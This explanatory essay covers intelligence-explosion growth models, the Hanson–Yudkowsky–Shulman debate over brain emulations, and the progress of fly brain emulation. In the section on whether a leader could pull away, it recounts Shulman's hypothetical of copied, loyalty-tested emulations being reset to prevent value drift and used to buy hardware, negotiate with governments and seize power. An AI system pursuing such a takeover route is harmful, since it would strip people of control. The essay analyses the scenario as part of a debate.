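Recent improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an improvement is useful only if the company also has a bigger computer to use it on, so progress on fixed hardware eventually stops. But they argue that companies expecting ever larger computers had little reason to look for methods that make the most of small ones, and that an AI system with a fixed supply of computing power might look for such methods.

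The available data are not enough to show which of the two formulas is right. Companies have rapidly added staff and computers at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. Cunningham and colleagues say that one attempt to estimate these effects, made by two of them, was inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labor and computing power to research teams or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the labor or twice the computing power. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had made a similar appeal. They found some sign of increasing returns in AI software but thought the estimates rested on weak data and badly specified models.

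### Tasks that resist automation

Human labor can become a bottleneck in the same way. In a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth that started much of this literature, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when automation would produce accelerating or even infinite growth. They stressed that growth may be limited by tasks that are essential but hard to improve, however good machines become at everything else.

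Suppose people still have to do 1% of the work in AI research, measured by the time it takes today. Even if machines did the other 99% instantly, research could go no more than 100 times faster. If engineers then halved the remaining human share every year, the maximum speed would double every year. The equation gives steady growth in this case, just as it does for a workforce that doubles every year. If β is 0.7, software doubles about 1.4 times a year. So although r is above 1, growth does not accelerate until the human share reaches zero or starts to shrink faster.

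Aghion, Jones and Jones also gave a stricter condition for infinite progress in finite time, which is that β must be negative. Davidson and Houlden explain that their condition differs because better software adds to research effort in their model. Without that link, even fully automated research on fixed hardware accelerates only if ideas get easier to find.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

AI systems now do part of the research on their successors, so a useful condition has to cover partial automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would be "self-sustaining", by which they mean that it would speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

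- r, the returns to research;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which AI capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%.

If AI systems did all the research and effort rose in step with S, the second and third numbers would multiply to 1, leaving the earlier condition that r must exceed 1. In this model, Good's intelligence explosion is not guaranteed, because one low number can keep the product below 1 even when AI does all the research.

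Applying the condition requires estimates. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems into one score. A doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With these values, progress sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

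Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain in productivity at about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Passing the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and add that labor is only part of research. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger, so self-sustaining acceleration in the near future remains possible.

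This conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of r. The threefold yearly gain in software efficiency is a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of a tenfold gain for all stages together. That would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, which the 9% figure exceeds. But if research inputs are growing faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation helps show what companies should measure, but it can't rule out that the loop has already passed the threshold.

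Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help with some parts of AI development much more than others, which would produce temporary spurts of progress. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a system, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would become only twice as efficient, and progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other one. The researchers report that AI agents given one such optimization problem quickly found cheap improvements but ran out of them after a few thousand dollars of spending.

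A self-sustaining acceleration might also be narrow. Algorithms are easy to test, so AI systems could keep getting better at improving them, and at mathematics and programming, while improving only slowly at messier work. This acceleration would not show up in economic data, but it could still give one company a large lead.

Economic feedback could make growth accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more computers and data. In the worked case with growing hardware, the computers doubled every year regardless of the software. Suppose instead that β is still 1.3 but the hardware added each year depends on how good the software is. By the general rule that Cunningham and colleagues use, growth would accelerate if a 10% improvement in software raised yearly additions of hardware by more than about 3%. So an r below 1 rules out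 an explosion in software alone, but not one in software and hardware together. The combined explosion would develop more slowly because it requires new factories and data centers. Local opposition can delay it further, and at least 20 American data center projects were canceled for that reason in the first three months of 2026.

### Weak and temporary loops

A self-improvement loop can make a large difference even if it never passes the threshold or passes it only temporarily. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows this with a model built around a reproduction number, similar to the number of new neutrons each neutron produces in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. The reproduction number is the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and divided by how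 much harder further progress becomes. For example, if an improvement could make research 6% more productive, half of that gain reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 2% harder, the reproduction number is 1.5. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if the number is above 1, and its effects fade if the number is below 1.

Burtsev derives several results from the equations without needing the actual numbers. One is that the general pace of research does not affect the threshold, because hiring more people speeds up the gains but also uses up the easy ideas faster. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence of a self-amplifying loop, and a loop that has just passed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for some time.

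The delay before an improvement starts to help with further research also limits growth. However fast the research becomes, the extra progress from a loop with a reproduction number of 2 can at most double once per delay. With a six-month delay, it could double every six months. For Yudkowsky's genetically enhanced generation, whose children need eighteen years to grow up, it could double only every eighteen years. Silicon can therefore speed up growth by shortening the delay, even when it doesn't change the threshold.

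The loop also weakens as a line of research nears its limits, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 again. A new kind of architecture could create new opportunities and start another explosion. On this account, there might be several explosions, each ending by itself.

To show how much such loops could matter, Burtsev simulates the time from 2026 until AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI).

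| Strength of the loop | Gain setting | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Never self-amplifying | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Briefly self-amplifying | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Strong but temporary | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

Even the loop that never amplifies itself brings ASI forward by 22 years. The loop that briefly amplifies itself brings AGI forward by 11 years and ASI by 71, compared with having no loop, although by its formula its reproduction number peaks at only about 1.06 and drops below 1 well before AGI. The short period above 1 explains little of this speedup, because feedback keeps adding to research productivity whether the number is above or below 1. By the time of AGI, feedback has made research about three and a half times as productive as it would otherwise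 be at that stage.

The years in the table depend on untested assumptions. Burtsev places AGI halfway to the limit of the present line of research and ASI four-fifths of the way. He also assumes that progress slows with the square of the remaining distance and that feedback takes six months to have an effect. The 24 years to AGI without a loop come from surveys of experts, who may already have allowed for some self-improvement in their answers. Burtsev chose the gain settings to produce different kinds of behavior and did not derive them from data. In the fastest scenario, ASI follows AGI in less than six months, so improvements made by AGI-level systems would not have taken effect before ASI arrived.

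A version of the model with several companies or countries bears on whether one project could pull far ahead. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8, so their improvements would fade if each worked alone. If each also gains 0.3 from the other's improvements, through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs, their combined reproduction number is 1.1. A takeoff could then be self-amplifying without being local to one company, which is close to what Hanson expected of an economy where know-how spreads easily. In Burtsev's simulations, companies that share a great deal go from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, while companies that keep their discoveries secret take 6.1 years, with the leader gradually moving ahead. The amounts of sharing are again invented, and companies that benefit from each other's improvements may still prefer to keep their best methods to themselves.

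## Brain emulation as a change of substrate alone

The growth models do not distinguish between software that makes a mind more intelligent and software that only makes it cheaper to run. Brain emulation can separate the two, because it moves a mind to silicon without changing its design. If a world full of such minds would still grow explosively, then explosive growth does not require minds to redesign themselves.

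Emulation would still bring silicon's other advantages, such as speed and easy copying. A thousand copies of one excellent engineer would be a far better team than a thousand average engineers, although no copy would think better than the original.

### From the first emulation to a new economy

Hanson set out his scenario in *Emulations Go Foom*, a November 2008 post. He called emulations "bots" there and "ems" in later work. In it, investors have little use for an emulation that costs more to run than a human worker, even after allowing for its speed, but exclusive rights to one that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars.

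Hanson thought that a project with a 1% chance of success might be worthwhile for society once its cost fell to a trillion dollars. He did not expect anyone to pay that much, because successful investors would keep only a small part of the benefit, and nobody able to spend a trillion would believe the project was feasible. Once an attempt cost less than a billion, he expected dozens of groups to try. A 1% chance of gaining even one trillion dollars is worth ten billion, which is ten times a billion-dollar investment.

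Most emulation projects would fail within a decade, since few investors accept losses for longer than that, and others would learn from the failures what to avoid. Eventually one project would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, and investors who heard the news would put enormous sums into its rivals. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected most rivals to be using a similar method already and doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

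To cut costs, the leader's engineers would next simplify the emulation in many ways, checking each time that the mind stayed sane. Hanson expected them to find several tenfold gains in efficiency easily, after which further gains would be hard to find and come mostly from many small improvements.

Companies would begin selling emulations when costs fell well below the wages of some profession whose members were available for scanning. Regulators might take months or years to approve the product, and employers would have to reorganize work around it. Different companies might be the first to build a good emulation, the first to sell one, and the first to reach much lower costs.

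James Miller, who also took part in the 2008 exchange, described an even earlier start in *Billion Dollar Bots*. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours, just to prove that its emulation worked. The emulation might run at a tenth of human speed. Each hour of human-speed thought would then cost $3 million, which would have to fall 100,000-fold before the emulation could compete with a worker who earns $30 an hour. If easy software gains made it a thousand times cheaper and hardware halved in price every two years, the remaining hundredfold drop would take about 13 years. On those assumptions, people would see the new economy coming for more than a decade. Miller expected governments to spend trillions meanwhile, in the hope of winning the race.

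In Hanson's scenario, owners then assign their fastest emulations to the most valuable projects, including building better emulations and computer chips. Growth speeds up across the world and settles at a new steady rate, as it did after farming and industry. The leading company makes trillions, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But Hanson did not see how any project could get far enough ahead to take over the world unless there was already a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

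### Why output could double in a month

In this scenario, ability improves and spreads gradually, because costs fall through many small steps, know-how leaks to rivals and customers need time to adapt. But economic growth would be far from gradual. Hanson explains why in *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015). In each earlier era, people could easily increase some inputs to production but not others. Farmers could have more children, but good land was scarce. Industrial economies can build machines quickly but cannot produce skilled workers as fast, so each additional machine is worth less than the last.

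Suppose machines and other capital earn a third of income and workers earn the rest. In the standard model of production, doubling capital while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 26%, while doubling both doubles it. In an emulation economy, factories could make the computers that run new workers as quickly as they make the machines those workers use. Growth would then depend on how long the factories and computers take to double their own number.

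Hanson concludes that such an economy might double in "a month, week, or even faster". In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about this world, the doubling time is roughly a month, and most of the growth comes from adding more emulations rather than from new inventions. The era might last only a year or two, but a typical emulation would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain and so would experience it as one or two thousand years. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson is a little more cautious, giving about a decade for the transition and a doubling time of a few months or less afterwards.

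In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson reports that the economist Bryan Caplan called monthly doubling the "single craziest claim" in the book. According to Hanson, Caplan still seemed to agree that standard growth models can predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. Elias Hakansson, commenting on the economics site Econlib in 2016, saw nothing strange in monthly doubling. An emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection, and he thought the supply of these could double every month.

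The growth models do not settle the matter because they take the factories' speed as given. If emulations began by using 1% of the world's electricity and became no more efficient, a year of monthly doublings would leave them needing about 41 times the world's present supply. Hanson accepts that land and raw materials on Earth would eventually run out but thinks the economy could grow enormously first. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a later study of AI and robots, also concludes that the amount of physical labor could ultimately double in days or weeks. But it expects AI-directed human workers and robot factories to come first, with nanotechnology as the last stage. Monthly doubling soon after the first cheap emulation would require factories to get much faster very quickly.

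Hanson's scenario also departs from his historical pattern in its source of growth. He thinks most growth in earlier eras came from better technology, whereas early growth in an emulation economy could come mainly from more workers and machines. So the change of substrate alone could bring both a growth rate in line with his series and a new source of growth.

### Whether cheaper emulations would also be smarter ones

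Yudkowsky at first saw a world of emulations as "just more of the same but faster", so he did not count it as an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. On this view, even a hundredfold jump in growth would not test his theory, because the design of the human brain would still be at the protected level.

His second answer was to Hanson's claim that efficiency gains would be easy. He wrote that claiming we could make an emulated bird run thousands of times more efficiently without understanding how it works is much stronger than claiming we could emulate the bird at all. Any technology that could do this to a human mind without driving it insane, he argued, would also be powerful enough to upgrade the mind.

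Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, and that the easy gains would come from removing the excess. A team could leave out chemical details one at a time and keep each change that did not affect how the emulation behaved. This would teach the team little about making the mind better, because they would be testing only whether it stayed the same. Similarly, an engineer can make a recording ten times smaller by discarding sounds that listeners cannot hear, without knowing how to compose better music.

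Yudkowsky's inference is stronger for later reductions in computation. Once the unnecessary detail is gone, the team can reduce computation further only by finding simpler procedures that do the work of whole groups of neurons. That requires knowing what those neurons contribute to thought, and the same knowledge would help the team improve them. Making the emulation more efficient and improving it would therefore start to merge at about the point where Hanson expects efficiency gains to get hard.

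In the same comment, Yudkowsky listed as one disadvantage of emulations that the brain is hard to modify without superhuman intelligence. This is consistent with his second answer only if he meant that upgrades are possible if large savings are. Both may still be out of reach for a long time.

He also objected that testing shortcuts on running emulations could amount to torture and murder. Hanson thought it was not obviously wrong to experiment on an emulation that had volunteered. Laws or moral concerns that restricted these experiments would slow both cost-cutting and upgrading.

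Some upgrades might require little understanding of how the brain works. Carl Shulman, another participant in the exchange, mentioned digital versions of intelligence-enhancing drugs. A team could try a simulated drug on a copy of an emulated brain for a week. Such changes would be no deeper than Yudkowsky's imaginary drugs, but each trial could take far less time than one on a living person.

### Shulman's model

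Shulman argued in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, posted on the same day as Hanson's scenario, that emulation could lead to an explosion even if it began as Hanson described. His argument starts when emulations can do skilled engineering for less than an engineer's wage. The leading project might have employed a few thousand people of mixed ability to get that far, but from then on, running more copies of its best engineer would be cheaper than hiring anyone. A copy could study an unfamiliar subject at high speed, and the project could then copy it many times. Only the supply of hardware would limit the size of the team.

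Shulman put this into an equation with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulations. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing available to the project, and the efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. The rate at which knowledge grows is then:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

He treated hardware, h, as fixed in the short run. He wrote that for knowledge to double steadily, e would have to be "a very specific function of s", and a different one for each value of h. Improvement would become very slow with much less hardware, and software would improve explosively at once with ten times as much.

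Shulman did not solve the equation for particular functions, but simple cases are easy to solve. If e = k × s, where k is a constant, the solution is s = s₀ × exp(hkt), where s₀ is the starting stock of knowledge and t is time. Knowledge then doubles every 0.69/(hk) years, whatever the amount of hardware. If e = k × s^0.3, the solution is s^0.7 = s₀^0.7 + 0.7hkt. Knowledge then follows a power law, growing roughly in proportion to t^1.43, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

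| Efficiency e | Knowledge on fixed hardware | With ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Grows by the same amount each year | Ten times as much each year |
| Proportional to s^0.3 | Each doubling takes 1.62 times as long as the last | The same history, ten times as fast |
| Proportional to s | Doubles at a constant pace | Doubling time a tenth as long |
| Proportional to s^1.3 | Each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last | The same acceleration, ten times as soon |

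The exponent in this table is r, the returns to research in the growth models. Shulman is right that, among these functions, only an exponent of exactly 1 gives steady doubling on fixed hardware. But the same function gives steady doubling on any amount of hardware, and a different one is needed only if the doubling time must also stay the same. More hardware cannot turn a process that is slowing down into one that is speeding up. In every solution, hardware h is multiplied by time t, so extra hardware only makes the same events happen sooner.

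Making events happen sooner can still matter a great deal. Suppose a project has used 10,000 researcher-years, perhaps 2,000 people working for five years, and then gets enough hardware to run a million emulated researchers. If efficiency is proportional to s^0.3, it rises about sixfold in the first year, whereas the 2,000 people would have raised it by 6% in that year. But after ten years on the same hardware, efficiency is only about 17 times its starting level. If efficiency were proportional to s, it would double every two and a half days. The project's progress therefore depends far more on the exponent than on the hardware, and in 2008 nobody had an estimate of the exponent for emulation software.

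The equation also leaves out the work that researchers duplicate when many work in parallel. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a later defense of his book, Hanson says that measured progress in some fields grows more like the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. With that correction, the million emulated researchers would raise efficiency by about 75% in the first year instead of sixfold.

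Growth in Hanson's scenario is steady without Shulman's special function because the amount of hardware keeps rising. As in the growth models, this rise produces a constant growth rate for any exponent below 1. If hardware, h, doubles every month and efficiency is proportional to s^0.3, where s is knowledge, then knowledge doubles about every three weeks and efficiency about every ten weeks.

That result assumes that hardware doubles monthly however efficient emulations become, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's account of growth. If each new computer can run twice as many workers, the economy can build the next computer sooner. In the simple model of production, with two-thirds of income going to labor, each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by about 59%. As long as efficiency keeps doubling, even slowly, growth keeps accelerating. A steady rate therefore requires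 a ceiling, such as a limit on efficiency or a minimum time for building a factory. Hanson expected easy gains to run out, but growth would not settle at a steady rate just because gains became harder to find. He did allow that growth might enter a still faster mode, or reach ultimate limits, within a few years.

### Whether the leader could pull away

Shulman's argument required the leading project to obtain a great deal of hardware. He thought the most likely route was a government takeover, since no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. A project that stayed private might earn money by selling games, music and books over the internet without revealing who made them, or make secret deals with a few dozen billionaires and company heads.

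Hanson called the argument a basic economic confusion. A company that can make something for less than it sells for becomes rich, but so do other companies, and any rich company can pay for research. Yudkowsky replied that the company with the cheapest emulations would also get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, the income an owner gives up by using something instead of selling or renting it.

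Suppose a company can run an emulated engineer for $10 an hour and sell its work for $100 an hour. If the company uses the engineer for its own research, it gives up $90 of profit on top of the $10 running cost. The research therefore costs it $100 an hour, the same as it costs a rival that hires a human engineer. Miller added that a rival with an inferior design could borrow as much as it needed, as long as lenders expected it to eventually make a profit.

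This answer works if the leader can rent out all its emulations at the going wage. Hanson's own scenario suggests that it could not at first, because regulators and customers would need months or years to accept the product. Until then, a company with hardware for a million emulated engineers would give up little by putting most of them to work on research. A rival could not match that team by borrowing money, since there may be only a few thousand human experts to hire. Shulman added that a company would probably lose sole control of its technology and much of the profit if it sold it, which is another reason to improve the technology before selling.

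The leader's advantage then depends on how long it can keep its design secret and how quickly gains get harder to find. In the worked case with the exponent of 0.3, suppose a rival obtains the technology a year late and then has the same amount of hardware. The leader's emulations are about six times as efficient at that point, but only about 34% more efficient a year later, because the rival has made the easy improvements too. With an exponent of 1, the leader would keep the enormous proportional advantage it gained during the first year. Hanson's confidence that rivals will catch up therefore rests on the same assumption as his confidence that efficiency gains will slow.

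Yudkowsky ended this part of the exchange by joking that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed and concluded that most fast improvements may be slow enough for others to join in, so anyone who expects an exception has to argue for it.

Shulman's argument for an exception relied on research and also on the unusually cohesive workforce that copying gives a leader. A project could scan a few people who share its aims, test their copies for loyalty, and regularly restore the copies from saved versions to keep their values from drifting. Millions of workers with the same aims could buy hardware in many countries, negotiate with governments and, if the project wanted power, enforce one another's obedience. None of this requires a redesigned mind, so if Shulman is right, a change of substrate alone could produce a local takeoff.

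Hanson doubted that copies would cooperate so well, because twins fight and ideological movements split. He argued that a for-profit project would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that few of them would be fanatically loyal. He also thought cheap emulations were no more likely to cause war than other technologies that displace competitors by lowering costs. Shulman answered that a government would choose people for loyalty and could monitor them closely.

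Twins are a poor test of whether copies would cooperate, because nobody has seen a million copies of one person try to work together. A government project fits Shulman's scenario better than Hanson's, because the government could postpone sales for as long as it liked. It would also only need the copies not to sell its secrets during the months when its lead mattered most, even if they disagreed about other things.

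### Improving the copy and improving the mind

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explains why brain emulation does not lead directly to superintelligence. He divides the argument for an intelligence explosion into three steps: people create AI at about the human level, someone extends it beyond the human level, and a series of ever more capable systems follows. The second step requires what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level minds, but it is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it would not make children more intelligent.

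Emulation has the same limitation, because once a model behaves just like the original brain, making it more accurate will not make it more intelligent. By contrast, engineers who reached human-level AI through machine learning could probably go further by improving the learning algorithm or training the system for longer. Chalmers concluded that emulation would need help from some other method to exceed human intelligence.

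His argument concerns intelligence rather than speed, but he also describes a "speed explosion" that emulations could cause without becoming any more intelligent. Suppose human-level minds design computer chips, and each doubling of chip speed takes two years of their own time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, but the designers then run on the faster chips, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This meets the definition of recursive self-improvement because each improvement makes the designers better at producing the next one, even though the design of their minds never changes.

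In practice, the time needed to manufacture and test each chip would limit this loop, as the delay does in Burtsev's model, so growth would be exponential instead of explosive. But the example shows that moving to silicon can itself create feedback. Emulation leaves out the redesign of how a mind thinks, but not all recursion.

### How long the two changes could stay apart

Emulated people could also do ordinary AI research. Chalmers thought they might help because large numbers of them could work at high speed, engineers could modify them, and scientists could learn from them how brains work. He therefore thought emulation was likely to lead soon to an extendible method.

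Shulman put the point more forcefully in a comment under Hanson's post. An emulation could study the relevant work for a hundred years in eight hours, which would require it to run about 110,000 times as fast as a human. A million copies could then work at a thousand times human speed for a month. That adds up to about 83 million years of research, with working human minds to experiment on. Shulman asked whether Hanson really believed that this would not be enough to build a superhuman AI.

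Hanson answered the objection in *Researcher Returns Diminish*. He estimated that, at past rates of progress, AI built by methods other than emulation would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. At its present growth rate, the economy would double about 20 times in three centuries. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain. If the economy then doubled every month and AI research kept pace with the rest of it, those would take ten months.

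He calculated that there would be 20 doublings to go instead of ten if half the growth of the emulation economy came from making more emulations rather than from new ideas. Studying emulated brains might speed up AI research, but he doubted that it would double the speed, because reading someone else's tangled code rarely teaches a programmer to write better code. Even if it did, five of the original ten doublings would remain, which would take five months. He expected an emulation to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling of the economy, so those five months would still feel like at least five centuries to the emulations.

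Hanson also considered an extreme version of the objection, in which the number of researchers grows from a thousand to a million, all of them emulations that are each a hundred times as good as today's average and run a million times as fast as humans. Progress might then be a hundred billion times faster, so three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second. He replied that these researchers would cost as much to run as a trillion human-speed emulations, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. He added that most useful innovation comes from outside formal research and that extra researchers bring diminishing returns.

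The reply depends mostly on its first part, about cost. If progress rose only with the square root of research effort, a hundred billion times the effort would still complete three centuries of research in about eight hours. But ten million human-speed emulations of ordinary ability would outnumber the original thousand researchers by only 10,000 to one. By the square-root rule, they would work 100 times as fast and finish the remaining 150 years of research in 18 months. A billion of them would need about eight weeks.

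On these figures, if emulations came first, the two changes would probably stay separate for between a few weeks and two years of calendar time. The period could be longer if AI research depends mainly on slow physical experiments or if governments keep most emulations from working on it, and shorter if upgrading emulated minds is easy. Hanson did not expect the separation to last either, since his own scenario includes companies that try larger reorganizations of their emulations' minds once the new economy is under way. He disagreed with Yudkowsky and Shulman mainly about whether the period would be long enough to matter. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience it as decades at least, while a human government might have time to pass one or two laws.

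The estimate depends on emulations arriving before other kinds of human-level AI. Hanson expected this mainly because those other kinds had progressed slowly, a reason that now looks weak. Trained AI systems already do part of the research on their successors, while nobody has emulated a human brain. If such systems reach the human level first, machines will already be redesigning minds when emulations arrive, and there will never be a period in which minds have moved to silicon but kept their human design.

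## What brain emulation research has achieved

Hanson's scenario requires emulation to arrive before other AI reaches the human level, and in 2008 that order seemed quite possible. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), an Oxford University technical report, laid out a roadmap after a workshop with experts from several fields. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that people could achieve emulation, unlike artificial intelligence, by extending existing technologies. They assumed that a model could reproduce what the brain does at some intermediate level of detail, without including every molecule.

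Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model an emulation only if it produces behavior through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain could recall the real memory. Nobody yet knows what level of detail an emulation needs. The report lists hormones, supporting cells and direct electrical links between neurons among the details that may or may not matter.

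### Maps, recordings and computers

An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity, and a computer that can run the resulting model. To make a map, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. AI programs now do most of the tracing, and people correct the errors, a job known as proofreading.

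The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how readily each fires. To estimate these values, researchers record living brains, often with molecules that glow when a neuron is active, and adjust the model until its activity matches the recordings. The figures below come mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Single neurons recorded at once |
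|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Roughly the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter, 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1.4% |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples from patients |

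Most large recordings take one to thirty measurements a second, which is too slow to catch individual electrical spikes in many neurons.

### The worm and the fly

Researchers finished the first map of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand on printed images. Forty years later, nobody has emulated the worm. One reason is that its wiring does not fully determine how signals travel. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate neurons and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the mapped connections.

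One of the most advanced worm simulations, BAAIWorm, connects 136 model neurons to a virtual body. It reproduces the zigzag path of a worm approaching an attractive chemical, but not the rest of the worm's behavior. Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held for about 20 steps, or 14 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms, if the error keeps falling at the same rate as more data is added.

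Progress on the fruit fly has been faster. In 2018, it took about 11 hours of human work to trace one fly neuron. At that rate, the whole brain would have taken nearly 800 working years. The FlyWire project, which published its map of a female fly's brain in 2024, needed only 33 years of proofreading. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord (the equivalent of a spinal cord), with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections.

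Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the 2024 map into a working model. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses the charge, and fires when the charge passes a threshold. The team took the connection strengths from the map and multiplied them all by the same number. They set that number so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would make a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

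According to a 2025 report that Shiu also co-wrote, the model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, such as which neurons would respond to a taste and what would happen if researchers silenced them. Because the model has only one adjustable number, this is good evidence that wiring carries a great deal of information about function. But the tests mainly covered two circuits, for feeding and for cleaning the antennae, while automated analysis of adult flies has identified over 100 behavioral states. The model's neurons are also silent until something stimulates them. Nor does the model learn, and an emulated worker that could not learn would be of little use to the employers in Hanson's scenario.

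### The embodied fly of 2026

In March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the startup Eon Systems, wrote on social media, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." In the company's video, a virtual fly walks toward slices of banana, stops to clean off dust, and eats.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest achievement, in which a team including Shiu connected his brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the model, and the program reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands from the brain to the body. It translates this activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, then compute the leg movements.

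The company acknowledged that it had chosen some links between brain and body by hand, and that the visual activity in the video had little influence on behavior. Hunger, hormones and learning were largely missing from the simulation. The company also said the results did not prove that wiring alone could reproduce everything a fly does.

Critics objected most to the trained controllers. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the demonstration, argues that a short script telling the fly to groom when dusty, eat when it tastes sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. The model left out the nerve cord, which coordinates a real fly's legs. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) similarly argues that a body with trained controllers could make even random signals look like fly behavior. The foundation, which promotes research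 on emulation, wants developers to compare a model's internal activity with a living fly's, including when the fly is not doing a task.

Andregg also claimed "behavioral accuracy" of 91%, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d’une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). Shiu's model had the same score in 2024, before it had a body. Eon's technical account doesn't include a measurement of how closely the virtual fly's behavior matched a real fly's. Two neuroscientists quoted in the Phonandroid article, Shahab Bakhtiari and Alexander Bates, found the company's evidence insufficient for such a large claim.

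The male fly map could help fill one of these gaps, since it includes the nerve cord. Its release set off another wave of demonstrations, in which fly brains appeared to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration had said that it was overtrained on one track and did not work on others.

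### From fly to mouse to human

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. The gap in brain volume is larger because mammals' neurons are bigger and more spread out. Volume determines how many images a map requires. The cost and memory figures in this table are published estimates per neuron multiplied by the number of neurons.

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
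|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume in cubic millimeters | 0.04 | About 440 | 1.2 million |
| Image data in terabytes | 80 | About 1 million | 2 to 2.8 billion |
| Cost of a map at $100 a neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Cost of a map at $1 a neuron | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| Chips needed to hold the model in memory | 1 | 4 to 8 | 4,500 to 9,000 |

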